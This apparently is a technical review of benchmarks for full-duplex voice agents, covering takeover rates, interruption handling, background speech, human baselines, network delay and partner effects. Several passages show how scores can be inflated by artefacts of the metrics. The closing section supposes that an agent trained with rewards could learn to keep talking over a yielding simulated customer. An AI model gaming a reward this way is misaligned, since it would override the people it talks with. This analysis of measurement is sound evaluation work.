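The largest improvement to Moshi's score required no training. In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) delayed the original model's prompt by three seconds, and the model's takeover rate in Candor pauses fell from 0.980 to 0.495.

| Moshi | Without delay | With 3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover in Candor pauses | 0.980 | 0.495 |
| Takeover in backchannel clips | 1.000 | 0.436 |
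| Backchannels per second | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Takeover at ends of turns | 0.941 | 0.748 |
| Relevance of replies to interruptions | 0.765 | 3.894 |
| Latency of replies to interruptions (s) | 0.257 | 1.159 |

The most likely explanation is that the delay lets Moshi finish any opening remark before the test begins, so the benchmark no longer counts that remark as a takeover. This would also explain the jump in relevance, since a model still delivering its opening is unlikely to address what the user says. With the delay, however, Moshi missed more finished turns and took 0.9 seconds longer to answer interruptions.

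Hsiao and colleagues used the delayed version as their baseline, which makes their comparison stricter. After they trained Moshi with rewards for timing, its takeover rate in Candor pauses was 0.486, which is about half the original 0.980 but an improvement of only two clips out of 216 over the delayed version.

An agent's voice can matter as much. PersonaPlex imitates a short voice sample, and the JSALT project ran it with two of the samples supplied with the model, keeping the weights, instructions and random seed the same. Changing the voice raised its takeover rate from 0.234 to 0.642 in synthetic pauses and from 0.343 to 0.718 in Candor pauses, and cut its response latency from 0.401 to 0.020 seconds. The takeover rates that PersonaPlex's developers reported work out at 63% of all the pause clips, compared with 33% for Kim's and 30% for Soltani and Boulianne's. Differences in set-up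 this large could reverse the order of most of the systems in the tables above.

The JSALT project ran each of its 11 configurations once, so its results don't show how much scores vary by chance. The configurations differ in voice, instructions, supporting software or weights. The closest to a repeat are two runs of KAME, a version of Moshi that consults a text model while it talks. The runs used different text models, and KAME's takeover rate in Candor pauses was 0.718 in one and 0.685 in the other.

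Chen, He and colleagues repeated their test using three random seeds. The standard deviation of the takeover rate was 0.007 in Candor pauses, 0.005 at the ends of turns and 0.018 in the backchannel clips. The agent's latency after interruptions was less stable, at 0.564, 0.670 and 0.562 seconds. Random variation in this agent's replies therefore shifted most takeover rates by only a percentage point or two, far less than a change of voice did for PersonaPlex.

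A model's score depends on which clips are used, and repeating the test on the same clips does not measure that variation. Soltani and Boulianne estimate it with 95% confidence intervals. For PersonaPlex on the English benchmark, the interval for the takeover rate is 25% to 35% in pauses and 14% to 37% in the backchannel clips. With only 55 clips, even a halved takeover rate may not be statistically significant. In Kim's results, DiffuPlex took over in 6 backchannel clips and the model it was based on took over in 12, but a paired statistical test found no significant difference.

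### Fast replies and human timing

The turn-taking test treats lower latency as better. Since negative latencies count as zero, an agent that is already talking when the user finishes gets the best possible latency score. One of the JSALT runs, an experimental version of PersonaPlex, had an average latency of 0.000 seconds and a perfect takeover rate at the ends of turns. It also took over in 99% of the Candor pauses.

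M3-DuplexBench, the benchmark by Fukuda and colleagues, adds a measure that penalises replies for being too early as well as too late. It compares each reply with the one that a person gave at the same point in the original recording:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i - h_i|$$

where *aᵢ* is the agent's latency at turn ending *i*, *hᵢ* is the person's, and *n* is the number of endings to which the agent replied. Suppose a person answered one question after 0.2 seconds and a harder one after 1.0. An agent that answered both instantly would have a perfect average latency of zero, but an error of 0.6 seconds. An agent that took 1.0 seconds over the easy question and 0.2 over the hard one would match the human average exactly and have an error of 0.8.

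In English conversation, the fastest agent was not measurably closer to human timing than one that took nearly three times as long to reply. The fastest was a version of Moshi trained with reinforcement learning, with an average latency of 0.58 seconds and an error of 1.47. BayLing-Duplex, another full-duplex model, averaged 1.67 seconds but had the lowest error, 1.42. The difference between the two errors is not statistically significant. A weakness of the error measure is that it treats one person's reply as correct, although someone else might reasonably have answered half a second sooner or later.

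M3-DuplexBench also examines whether short, isolated clips are a fair test. In both English and Japanese, it contains about an hour of real recorded casual conversation and about an hour of question-and-answer dialogue in synthetic speech. Fukuda and colleagues ran six models on the conversations under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the current turn, much as in Full-Duplex-Bench. In the second, it also received up to about two minutes of earlier user speech and responded as it went along. In the third, the researchers supplied both sides of the earlier conversation, treating the human partner's original speech as the model's own.

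When Moshi heard the current turn alone, its takeover rate was only 2.5 percentage points higher at the ends of turns than in pauses. When it also heard both sides of the earlier conversation, the difference was 54.0 points. The difference for PersonaPlex changed much less, from 62.1 points to 66.9, and J-Moshi, a Japanese version of Moshi, got worse, from 46.5 to 26.8. Moshi's poor early results on Full-Duplex-Bench may therefore be partly due to starting each clip without context.

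A drawback of supplying both sides is that the model never has to continue from its own earlier replies. When the models produced their own replies, the recorded user sometimes responded to things the models had never said. All six models distinguished pauses from endings less well in that condition than when the researchers supplied both sides.

The kind of conversation also affected how often J-Moshi replied, from 31.5% of turn endings in casual conversation to 77.9% in question-and-answer dialogue. A question makes it much clearer that the user expects a reply, whereas a casual remark may not need one.

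### The French version and human scores

Soltani and Boulianne built two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench, using real speech for all the tests. One uses telephone calls between Canadian French speakers, mostly friends and family, recorded in 1996. The other uses European French calls about hotel bookings, in which customers believed they were talking to a machine but a person gave the replies. The Canadian version has 487 clips and covers all four tests. The European version has 284 clips and leaves out backchannels because the recordings contained too few.

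Some thresholds differ from those in the English benchmark. Pauses must be longer than 0.7 seconds, and the gap between turns can be up to a second. Scores in the two languages are therefore only roughly comparable.

English-speaking agents kept much of their timing when the user spoke French. Freeze-Omni took over in 53% of English pauses and 54% of pauses in both French sets. PersonaPlex varied more, taking over in 30% of pauses in English, 45% in Canadian French and 23% in European French. The relevance of PersonaPlex's replies to interruptions fell from 4.7 out of 5 in English to below 0.2 in French. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that handling pauses depends mainly on detecting silence, while answering an interruption requires understanding it. However, the recordings differ in setting and formality as well as language.

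The most useful addition is a set of scores for human speakers. Soltani and Boulianne scored the human partner's side of each original French conversation as if it were an agent's.

| Measure (better direction) | People, Canadian calls | PersonaPlex, Canadian calls | People, hotel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover in pauses (low) | 0.193 | 0.447 | 0.040 |
| Takeover at ends of turns (high) | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.990 |
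| Response latency, seconds (low) | 0.172 | 0.883 | 0.329 |
| Backchannel divergence (low) | 0.586 | 0.818 | – |
| Takeover after interruptions (high) | 0.860 | 0.733 | 0.921 |
| Latency after interruptions, seconds (low) | 1.585 | 0.347 | 2.153 |

Friends on the telephone took over in 19% of each other's pauses and let 23% of finished turns pass without a full reply. People helping with hotel bookings came much closer to perfect scores, which suggests that the benchmark's timing criteria suit service calls better than chats. In both settings, people took more than 1.5 seconds on average to answer an interruption. PersonaPlex was several times faster, so it scores better than the human speakers on that measure.

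In the French results, the column labelled "rating" contains relevance scores from Llama 3.3, a language model, not ratings from listeners. In the hotel calls, a French-speaking chain of separate programs also scored higher than the human speakers (3.47 against 2.83), although the confidence intervals overlap. Soltani and Boulianne argue that optimising the benchmark's measures can conflict with natural conversation. Their evidence shows that real people do not get the best scores, but not whether listeners would prefer an agent that did.

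Lin and colleagues call their metrics "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave developers to decide which behaviours suit their purpose. They acknowledge that they have not linked the metrics to human preferences, and suggest studies of human judgment as future work. Their results table nevertheless has an arrow beside every measure to show whether higher or lower is better, and most later papers repeat the arrows. Kim keeps most of them but drops the one for backchannel frequency, where more is not necessarily better.

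## Tests of overlapping, hesitant and background speech

Full-Duplex-Bench mostly tests what an agent does while the user is talking. People also make sounds while the agent is talking, and it should stop for some of them and ignore the rest. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by playing recorded speech over the agent's answer.

| Scenario | Clips | What plays over the agent | Right action |
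|---|---|---|---|
| User interruption | 200 | a new request in the user's voice | stop and answer |
| User backchannel | 98 | "yeah" or "mm-hmm" in the user's voice | carry on |
| Talking to someone else | 100 | the user's voice, 8 decibels quieter and muffled | carry on |
| Background speech | 100 | another voice on an unrelated topic, 15 decibels quieter | carry on |

The paper lists 99 backchannels, but *ReFrame* (2026), a study of how to run such agents with less computation, counts 98, for a total of 498 clips. Every voice is synthetic. Added echoes simulate a user who has turned away from the microphone or a stranger across the room.

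### When stopping is the right action

A speech recogniser transcribes the agent's speech, and GPT-4o gives its behaviour after the overlap one of four labels. *Respond* means that the agent addresses the overlapping speech, and *resume* means that it carries on with what it was saying. *Uncertain* covers replies such as "Could you repeat that?", and *unknown* covers both irrelevant replies and silence. Software also measures stop latency and response latency:

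$$t_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{agent stops}} - t_{\text{user starts}}, \qquad t_{\text{resp}} = t_{\text{agent starts again}} - t_{\text{user ends}}$$

Suppose an agent is giving a driver directions. At 3.0 seconds the driver says "Wait, I need petrol first", finishing at 4.5. The agent falls silent at 3.3 and starts describing a new route at 5.1, so its stop latency is 0.3 seconds and its response latency is 0.6. This is good behaviour. Now suppose the driver instead says "Wait, I'll get your juice in a minute" to a child in the back seat. If the agent stops and replies with the same latencies, the driver misses the directions and gets an unwanted reply.

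Stop latency should therefore be low for interruptions and high in the other three scenarios, so neither a higher nor a lower average over all four is better. Both remarks begin with "Wait", so an agent that always stops within 0.3 seconds has probably not told them apart.

### Which scenarios separate the agents

Lin, Kuan and colleagues tested two open systems and three commercial ones, including Amazon's Nova Sonic. Each cell below shows the share of clips in which the agent took the right action, and then its average stop latency.

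| Agent | Interruption | Backchannel | Talking to someone else | Background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78%, 0.23 s | 70%, 0.21 s | 2%, 0.18 s | 4%, 0.18 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72%, 1.42 s | 80%, 0.66 s | 25%, 1.39 s | 25%, 0.98 s |
| Moshi | 50%, 1.16 s | 6%, 0.42 s | 19%, 0.87 s | 7%, 0.54 s |
| Gemini Live | 33%, 2.20 s | 93%, 0.66 s | 99%, 1.69 s | 30%, 0.95 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24%, 2.25 s | 98%, 0.64 s | 90%, 1.77 s | 98%, 1.05 s |

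GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking after about 0.2 seconds, whatever the sound was. It handled interruptions best, but it also answered 91% of the remarks meant for someone else and 93% of the background speech. Nova Sonic ignored almost everything, including 71% of the real interruptions.

The systems differ most on side remarks and background speech, with some handling almost none correctly and others almost all. Backchannels are easier, and every agent except Moshi kept talking after at least 70% of them. Gemini Live ignored nearly every side remark but answered 70% of the background speech, even though it was quieter and in a different voice. Gemini Live may rely more on the words than the sound, since a remark like "Hey Grandma" shows who the user is addressing.

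The high stop latencies are hard to interpret. Nova Sonic kept talking through 98% of the background speech, so there should have been few stops to measure, yet its average stop latency is 1.05 seconds. After backchannels, three agents have almost the same latency, 0.64 to 0.66 seconds, which is roughly how long a backchannel might last. The software may be measuring how long both voices overlapped. If so, the value cannot exceed the length of the user's speech, and it would be the same for an agent that stopped when the user did as for one that never stopped.

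*DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark of memory in voice agents, reports the median stop latency, the 90th percentile and the share of stops within 800 milliseconds, leaving out cases with no valid stop. This keeps false stops out of the results but hides how often the agent fails to stop. An agent that stopped for only 10 interruptions in 100, each time after 0.3 seconds, would look better than one that stopped for all 100 after 0.6 seconds. Reports of stop latency should also give the share of interruptions that made the agent stop.

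### Newer results and averaged scores

Agents have since improved on the two tasks that are easier to define. In the *DiffuPlex* paper's October 2026 results, two settings of the model responded to 95% and 96% of interruptions and resumed after 92% and 91% of backchannels. In *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that responded to 72% of interruptions and resumed after 96% of backchannels. They did not report results for the other two scenarios, where GPT-4o Realtime did poorly.

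All four labels matter because a low *respond* rate can mean either that an agent ignored a distraction or that the distraction disrupted it. The agent that Chen, He and colleagues built answered only 8% of side remarks and 6% of background speech, far less than Freeze-Omni or Moshi. But it resumed its own sentence in only 25% and 23% of those clips, respectively. In roughly two-thirds of the clips it did neither, so it was often silent, irrelevant or confused.

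Some developers now report a single score for the whole test. According to *Built In Conversational Interactivity*, an article from May 2026, a model from Thinking Machines Lab scored 77.8 for "average quality" and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 47.8. Such averages can hide a serious weakness because the right action in three of the four scenarios is to keep talking. If each scenario had equal weight and only the right action counted, an agent that never reacted would score 75. On the same basis, Nova Sonic's 2025 results would average 77.5, even though it scored 24% on interruptions.

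*Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies the v1.5 labels to scripted Chinese and English conversations recorded by professional actors, and gives separate scores for interruptions and rejection. The interruption score counts only *respond* as correct. The rejection score covers backchannels, speech to or from other people, and pauses. Gemini 2.5 scored 79.8 on interruptions and 36.5 on rejection, while the winning team in the paper's challenge scored 79.3 and 72.2. Freeze-Omni scored 29.6 on interruptions, compared with 72% on the synthetic clips. The recordings and languages both differ, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

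### Changes in the agent's voice

Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 also compares the agent's voice before and after an interruption, using only the clips where the agent responded. It measures speaking rate, the average and variability of pitch and loudness, and a program's estimate of how listeners would rate the speech quality. Lin, Kuan and colleagues expect a good agent to restart slightly faster and higher in pitch, without a loss of quality.

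GPT-4o Realtime sped up by 19 words per minute and raised its pitch a little. Moshi sped up by 60 words per minute while its pitch fell, which the paper describes as hurried. Only Nova Sonic's estimated quality fell significantly. These measures can reveal a garbled restart, but it is less clear what counts as good behaviour for them than for the labels. The agent says something different after the interruption, which could change its pace, and the test has no recordings of people restarting in the same situations.

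### Emergencies and the limits of counting interruptions

In v1.5, only the user interrupts. The agent should sometimes interrupt too, just as a person would interrupt someone about to light a stove in a room that smells of gas. *FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of interruption among its six scenarios, all of which use synthetic speech. In the table, "ends its turn" means that the agent abandons what it was saying.

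| Scenario | Measure (better direction) | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | VITA-1.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User finishes a turn | takeover rate (high) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| User pauses | takeover rate (low) | 0.550 | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.835 |
| User interrupts | agent ends its turn (high) | 0.462 | 0.539 | 0.226 | 0.935 |
| User describes an emergency | takeover rate (high) | 0.390 | 0.535 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
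| User backchannels | agent ends its turn (low) | 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Agent should backchannel | takeover rate (low) | 0.578 | 0.608 | 0.578 | 0.045 |

Moshi and Freeze-Omni seem to do best in emergencies, but they interrupt a lot in general. GPT-4o also rated, from 0 to 5, whether each agent's words showed that it had recognised the danger. Moshi scored 0.81. Gemini scored 2.19, the highest of the four, although it never cut in. The takeover rate was therefore high for the agents with poor turn-taking and zero for the agent that best understood the situation.

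FLEXI's backchannel results conflict with those of v1.5. In FLEXI, Moshi gave up its turn after only 2% of backchannels, but in v1.5, GPT-4o labelled 92% of Moshi's behaviour after backchannels as *unknown*. FLEXI checks whether the agent stops talking, whereas v1.5 checks whether it continues the same thought after the backchannel. An agent that keeps talking but becomes incoherent could therefore pass FLEXI's test and fail v1.5's.

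Lu and colleagues found a similar problem when models failed to stop for an interruption. One of their two models often mixed the user's words into its own answer and became incoherent, while the other usually finished its original answer sensibly. Stop latency alone would not show this difference, because both models had failed to stop.

### Frequent interruptions and noise

*FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark despite its similar name, tests agents with 293 synthetic conversations containing 1,196 interruptions. The user waits 6 to 10 seconds between remarks in the easy version and 2 to 4 seconds in the hard one. Its measures include the share of interruptions for which the agent stops and how often it answers the new remark after stopping. Multiplying these two gives the share of interruptions that the agent handled fully.

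| Agent | Stops, easy / hard | Answers after stopping, easy / hard | Does both, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 83% / 73% | 79% / 75% | 66% / 55% |
| VITA-1.5 | 76% / 78% | 55% / 46% | 41% / 36% |
| Freeze-Omni | 67% / 49% | 36% / 18% | 24% / 9% |

VITA-1.5 stopped more often than Moshi in the hard version but handled far fewer interruptions fully, because it often failed to answer. All three agents stopped most reliably when the user asked them to repeat something, but two of them then answered that request worse than any other kind of interruption. Follow-up questions had the reverse pattern.

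FD-Bench also reports the median delay before the agent stops and before it speaks again. Moshi took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to stop. The other two agents had medians above 10 seconds in some conditions, which Peng and colleagues attribute partly to detection errors and partly to unstable server software. The benchmark also records how often and how early an agent cuts into the user's speech. All three agents cut into roughly 20% to 35% of the user's remarks, typically about two seconds before the end.

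Peng and colleagues put noise in the gaps between the user's remarks. The noise interrupted Moshi in 39% to 48% of gaps and Freeze-Omni in about 6%. The strict threshold of Freeze-Omni's voice detector probably filtered out the noise, and may also explain why Freeze-Omni missed so many real interruptions.

As continuous background noise rose from faint to as loud as the user, Moshi's median delay before replying fell from 3.1 seconds to 1.3, so a score based on delay alone would have improved. But GPT-4o's rating of the replies fell from 4.5 to 3.7 out of 10. Peng and colleagues suspect that Moshi mistook the noise for user input.

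### Hesitant speakers and tool use

Synthetic users rarely hesitate as people do, so *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 recordings from 12 speakers, including non-native speakers of English. Most were made on built-in microphones. The recordings contain fillers such as "um", pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. Each request is followed by 30 seconds of sound from the speaker's room, to give the agent time to answer.

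The agents must also use software tools, for example to search for flights or cancel an order. The tools are simulated and return results instantly, so any delay comes from the agent and its connection. An agent completes a task only if it chooses exactly the right tools and gives them the right information.

Lin, Chen and colleagues count a reply as an interruption if it begins before the user has finished. Their percentages leave out requests that received no reply, so an agent can improve its rate by staying silent in difficult cases. The fourth column below therefore gives the number of requests, out of 100, that each agent answered without interrupting.

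| Agent | Replied | Interrupted, when it replied | Replied without interrupting | First word / answer (s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 96% | 13.5% | 83 | 6.36 / 6.89 | 60% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 92% | 14.1% | 79 | 7.03 / 7.26 | 49% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 78% | 19.2% | 63 | 3.95 / 4.25 | 54% |
| Grok | 94% | 25.5% | 70 | 5.97 / 6.65 | 43% |
| Ultravox | 96% | 47.9% | 50 | 3.88 / 8.40 | 41% |
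| Chain of separate programs | 100% | 33.0% | 67 | 8.78 / 10.12 | 45% |

Gemini Live 3.1 gave the fastest answers but said nothing in 22 cases. In 86% of those, it had called the tools without telling the user the result. Ultravox started speaking soonest on average, but 88% of its responses began with a filler such as "Let me check on that", and its real answer came more than four seconds later. A latency score based on the first word would rank Ultravox above GPT-Realtime, although Ultravox interrupted more than three times as often.

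Calling a tool before the user finishes can cause errors even if the agent doesn't speak. In one recording, the user changed a flight's destination from Rome to Milan and its date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 began its search 2.3 seconds before the user finished, and searched for Rome. Only GPT-Realtime handled the whole request correctly. Grok called tools early most often, in 41.6% of cases, but interrupted in only 25.5%, so early tool calls and early speech need separate measures.

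The interruption rate counts backchannels as interruptions. In *A Frontend-Backend Architecture for Tool Calls in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of their own agent, which interrupted in 51% and 54% of cases. GPT-Realtime's rate was again 13.5%. They explain that their agent typically responded to the user's pauses with acknowledgements such as "Okay, I am here", and usually still received the whole request. That makes the errors less harmful to the task, but some users might well find these remarks intrusive.

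### How network delay changes a timing score

*InteractionBench* tests timing, spoken tasks, whispering and consistency over long conversations, using 221 items across 13 scenarios. Its timing items cover the agent's backchannels, pauses, turn endings, user backchannels and interruptions. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items, Gemini Live 77%, GPT-Realtime 70% and PersonaPlex 68%. A chain of separate programs passed every user-backchannel item because it did not listen while speaking, but it passed only 23% of the interruption items.

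GPT-Live's lead depends on whether network delay is counted. The benchmark times each agent's speech from when the user would hear it, and GPT-Live's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. Its server provides timestamps, which the researchers used to remove the delay and rescore the same recordings.

| GPT-Live | As the user hears it | With the delay removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses passed | 23 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
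| Turn endings passed | 29 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| All timing items passed | 86% | 56% |

The pauses in the test also last 1.5 seconds. GPT-Live usually started speaking during the pause, but its words reached the user after the pause had ended. Under the rule, an agent fails only if a word begins within the pause, so it can pass even if it talks over the second half of the user's sentence. At the ends of turns, the delay made many early starts look like well-timed replies.

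The score with the delay reflects what a user on that connection would hear, while removing the delay gives a score closer to the model's own timing. On a faster connection, the same model would talk over the user more often. The other commercial services do not report times from their own clocks, so the benchmark cannot measure how much the delay improves their scores.

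## Tests against a partner that responds

Most of the tests described so far play the user's side from a recording, so the user never reacts. If an agent interrupts a person who is giving their address, the person would probably stop and then repeat the part the agent talked over, but a recording keeps playing. If the agent goes quiet, a person might ask whether it is still there, but a recording runs out. Tests with recorded audio can show that speech overlapped or that a silence began, but not how the user and the agent would have recovered.

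*DuplexAct* divides eight behaviours according to whether a recording can test them. Waiting through a pause, ignoring background speech, responding when the user finishes a turn and backchannelling depend on what the user says, so a recording is enough. Tests of stopping for the user, continuing to speak through a distraction, recovering after an interruption and interrupting the user need timing that adapts to the agent. A recorded interruption, like those in Full-Duplex-Bench, may come after the agent has finished speaking.

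### A voice model as the examiner

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the recording with a second voice agent, called the examiner, which is GPT-Realtime. A program passes audio between the two agents in 10-millisecond pieces and records each agent on its own channel.

The examiner works through a series of goals. In one scenario it plays a diner who asks for a table, gives the size of the party and requests a window seat, leaves a name and number, and then asks the agent to confirm the booking. It moves to the next goal only when the agent has completed the current one, and otherwise repeats or rephrases its request.

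Each scenario runs at two paces. The fast examiner can speak as soon as a step is complete, or murmur approval, even if the agent is still talking. The slow examiner waits for the end of the agent's turn or a long pause before speaking.

A speech recogniser produces a transcript with timings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash finds each turn-taking event in it and rates the agent's fluency at that event from 1 to 5. A 5 means smooth, human-like flow with little overlap and no awkward pauses, a 3 means noticeable delays or repetition, and a 1 means that the conversation keeps breaking down. Irrelevant or mistaken replies also lower the rating, so it measures more than timing. Gemini also rates how well the agent follows instructions and, outside the everyday tasks, gives one score for the skill being tested.

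The table shows the average fluency ratings over the first 75 seconds, with the fast examiner's result before the slow examiner's.

| Task family | What the examiner does | GPT-Realtime | Moshi | Freeze-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | makes bookings, orders and plans | 3.74 / 3.97 | 3.73 / 3.86 | 3.14 / 2.98 |
| Correction | changes an earlier detail, such as a cold coffee to a hot one | 4.20 / 3.84 | 3.93 / 4.07 | 3.46 / 3.43 |
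| Entity tracking | refers to options indirectly, as in "the quieter one" | 3.72 / 4.19 | 3.84 / 4.24 | 3.49 / 3.54 |
| Safety | makes risky requests | 4.51 / 4.27 | 3.92 / 4.22 | 3.62 / 4.00 |

Moshi did better with the slow examiner in every family, while GPT-Realtime improved in two and got worse in two. On corrections, GPT-Realtime led by 0.27 points when the examiner was fast, and Moshi led by 0.23 when it was slow. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so this reversal could be due to chance. GPT-Realtime's examiner was also another copy of the same model.

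Fluency usually declined slowly as the conversations went on, which a test made of short separate clips would miss.

Lin and colleagues checked the ratings by asking people to score 120 of the sessions independently. Gemini's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.69 for safety, 0.68 for following instructions, 0.63 for entity tracking, 0.61 for fluency and 0.59 for corrections. Gemini's fluency ratings therefore account for about 38% of the variation in the human ratings (0.61 squared). Lin and colleagues consider Gemini a reliable substitute for human scorers and attribute the moderate agreement on fluency to the subjectivity of timing. They may be right, but they don't report how well the human annotators agreed with one another, which would show how much better a judge model could do. For now, the ratings seem good enough to place GPT-Realtime above Freeze-Omni, but a gap of 0.2 points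 between two agents means little.

### A simulated caller with adjustable timing

The examiner's pace has only two settings, and GPT-Realtime controls exactly when the examiner speaks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated customer whose timing follows explicit rules. GPT-4.1, a text model, writes the customer's lines, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The conversation advances in 200-millisecond steps, and the clock stops while GPT-4.1 runs, so slow computation never sounds like hesitation.

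By default, the customer waits for one second of silence before replying. If the agent interrupts, the customer keeps talking for one second and then stops. If the customer interrupts the agent, the customer keeps talking for up to five seconds before stopping. Every two seconds, a language model also checks whether the customer should interrupt or backchannel. Researchers can change any of these numbers and see how the change affects the agent.

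The study's three agents had very different weaknesses on 278 customer-service tasks. With realistic noise, accents and interruptions, OpenAI's agent responded every time it should have, but correctly ignored only 6% of backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people. xAI's agent ignored 57% of them, but interrupted the customer 84 times per 100 turns, compared with 14 for OpenAI's.

A simulated customer can also make mistakes. Two reviewers examined 91 failed conversations to find who made the first critical error. The customer made it in 9 of the 43 failures on tasks that were hard for voice agents even with clear audio, and in 5 of the 48 on tasks that became hard only under realistic conditions. Ray and colleagues add that their simulated customer is more patient than real people, so an agent that leaves long silences may do better in the test than on a real call.

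*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) extends this simulator so that the timing of the customer's interruptions can depend on which software tool the agent is running and how much of its reply the customer has actually heard.

### How much of a score comes from the partner

An examiner or a simulated customer reacts to the agent, but every agent meets the same one, so we can't tell from the results how much they would change with a different partner. *F-Actor* (2026) evaluates a model by having two copies of it talk to each other. The partner therefore changes whenever the agent does, and their contributions can't be separated.

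In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) paired each of three open models, PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, with itself and with both of the others. The six pairings produced 7,560 one-minute conversations in 140 scenarios. In some scenarios the models cooperated, for example as doctor and patient. In others their aims conflicted, as when a caller tried to get a guest's cottage number out of a receptionist. The models swapped roles and took turns to speak first. They ran in synchronized 80-millisecond steps, and each received the audio the other had produced one step earlier, so network delay did not affect the conversations.

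Kim and colleagues then calculated *eta-squared*, the share of the variation in a score that one factor explains. In the invented example below, two agents each talk to two partners, and the score is how often the agent takes the turn when the partner finishes.

| | Partner X | Partner Y | Agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Partner's mean | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

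The partner's share is

$$\eta^2_{\text{partner}} = \frac{\sum (\bar{x}_{p} - \mu)^2}{\sum (x - \mu)^2}$$

where *x* is the score in a cell, *x̄ₚ* is the mean for that cell's partner, μ is the overall mean, and both sums run over all four cells. The cells differ from 0.60 by −0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and 0.35, and the squares of these numbers add up to 0.21. The partners' means are each 0.20 away from 0.60, which gives 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 on top. The partner therefore explains 0.16/0.21, or 76% of the variation. The same calculation with the agents' means gives 0.04/0.21, or 19%. The remaining 5% belongs to the combination, because switching from X to Y raises B's score by more than A's.

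The real study had seven task types and 63 cells, one for each combination of agent, partner and task type. The table gives the shares for the study's four timing measures. The shares don't always add up to 1 because of rounding.

| Measure | Agent | Partner | Combination | Task and remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into the partner's pauses | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Backchannels | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
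| Interruptions that make the partner give way | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Taking the turn when the partner finishes | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

How often an agent cuts into pauses depends mostly on the agent, while whether it takes the turn when the partner finishes speaking depends much more on the partner. Backchannelling depends unusually heavily on the combination of the two. PersonaPlex backchannelled far more to Raon-SpeechChat than in any other pairing, and MiniCPM-o almost stopped backchannelling when it talked to itself.

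The partner's score of 0.65 at turn endings may partly reflect how the researchers defined the measure. They counted a silence of at least one second as the end of a turn, and an agent took the turn only if it spoke for a full second before the partner resumed. A partner that soon resumes therefore lowers any agent's score. MiniCPM-o decides only about once a second whether to speak or listen, which probably gives the agent more time, and all the agents took the turn far more often after MiniCPM-o than after the other partners.

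The shares also depend on which models took part. If the three partners had behaved almost identically, the partner's share would have been close to zero. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fourth model, Lychee-FD, and found the same overall pattern in the timing measures. They did not test any agent with a human partner, so the 0.65 figure may not hold for calls with people.

Human timing may also depend on the pair. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* found longer gaps between turns in autistic pairs than in other pairs, and longer gaps in both groups when they had a task to do. The study suggests that people adjust to their partner and situation instead of aiming for one ideal gap, but two people who each prefer longer gaps would produce the same result without adjusting to each other.

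### Rankings and rewards

A ranking can be correct even when the partner explains a large share of the variation in scores. In the invented table, the partner explains 76% of the variation, yet agent B beats agent A with both partners. The order can reverse if each agent is tested with a different partner. A scores 0.65 with Y and B scores 0.45 with X, so comparing those two results would put the weaker agent first.

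A large combination share is a more serious problem, because then even a shared partner may favour one agent. An extreme case is the fluency ratings for corrections in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2. If we treat the fast and slow examiners as two partners and apply the same formula to GPT-Realtime and Moshi, the agent explains less than 1% of the variation, the examiner's pace 16%, and the combination 83%. With one average per cell, chance differences also count towards the combination, so its true share could be lower. Still, ratings from only one pace would not justify calling either agent more fluent at handling corrections.

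Kim and colleagues report a similar case, in which each agent pressed a partner for permission to do something. They measured the agent's share of the time when only one side was talking. With MiniCPM-o as the partner, PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o each spoke for 56% of that time. With Raon-SpeechChat as the partner, PersonaPlex spoke for 45% and MiniCPM-o for 21%. A test with MiniCPM-o as the sole partner would have shown no difference between the two agents.

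Averaging over several partners helps, but the average depends on which partners are included. When both sides were competing to promote a product, Raon-SpeechChat averaged 69% of the speaking time against the two other original models. Adding Lychee-FD as an opponent lowered that to 62%, although Raon-SpeechChat had not changed. A leaderboard based on live conversations should therefore show the result for each named partner.

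The same problem would affect training. GRPO reinforces responses that score above their group's average. Suppose one group contains agent A's behaviour with partner Y and agent B's with partner X. Training would reinforce A's behaviour, because 0.65 is higher than 0.45, even though B's works better with either partner. Every response in a group should therefore be generated with the same partner, in the same state. Developers would also need to change partners between groups, or the agent could learn tricks that work with only one of them. The simulated customer in τ-Voice always gives way after a second, so an agent rewarded for winning the floor could learn to keep talking over people.

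Rewarding an agent for taking finished turns would partly reward it for having a cooperative partner. The measure of cutting into pauses is a safer basis for reward in this respect, because 74% of its variation came from the agent.

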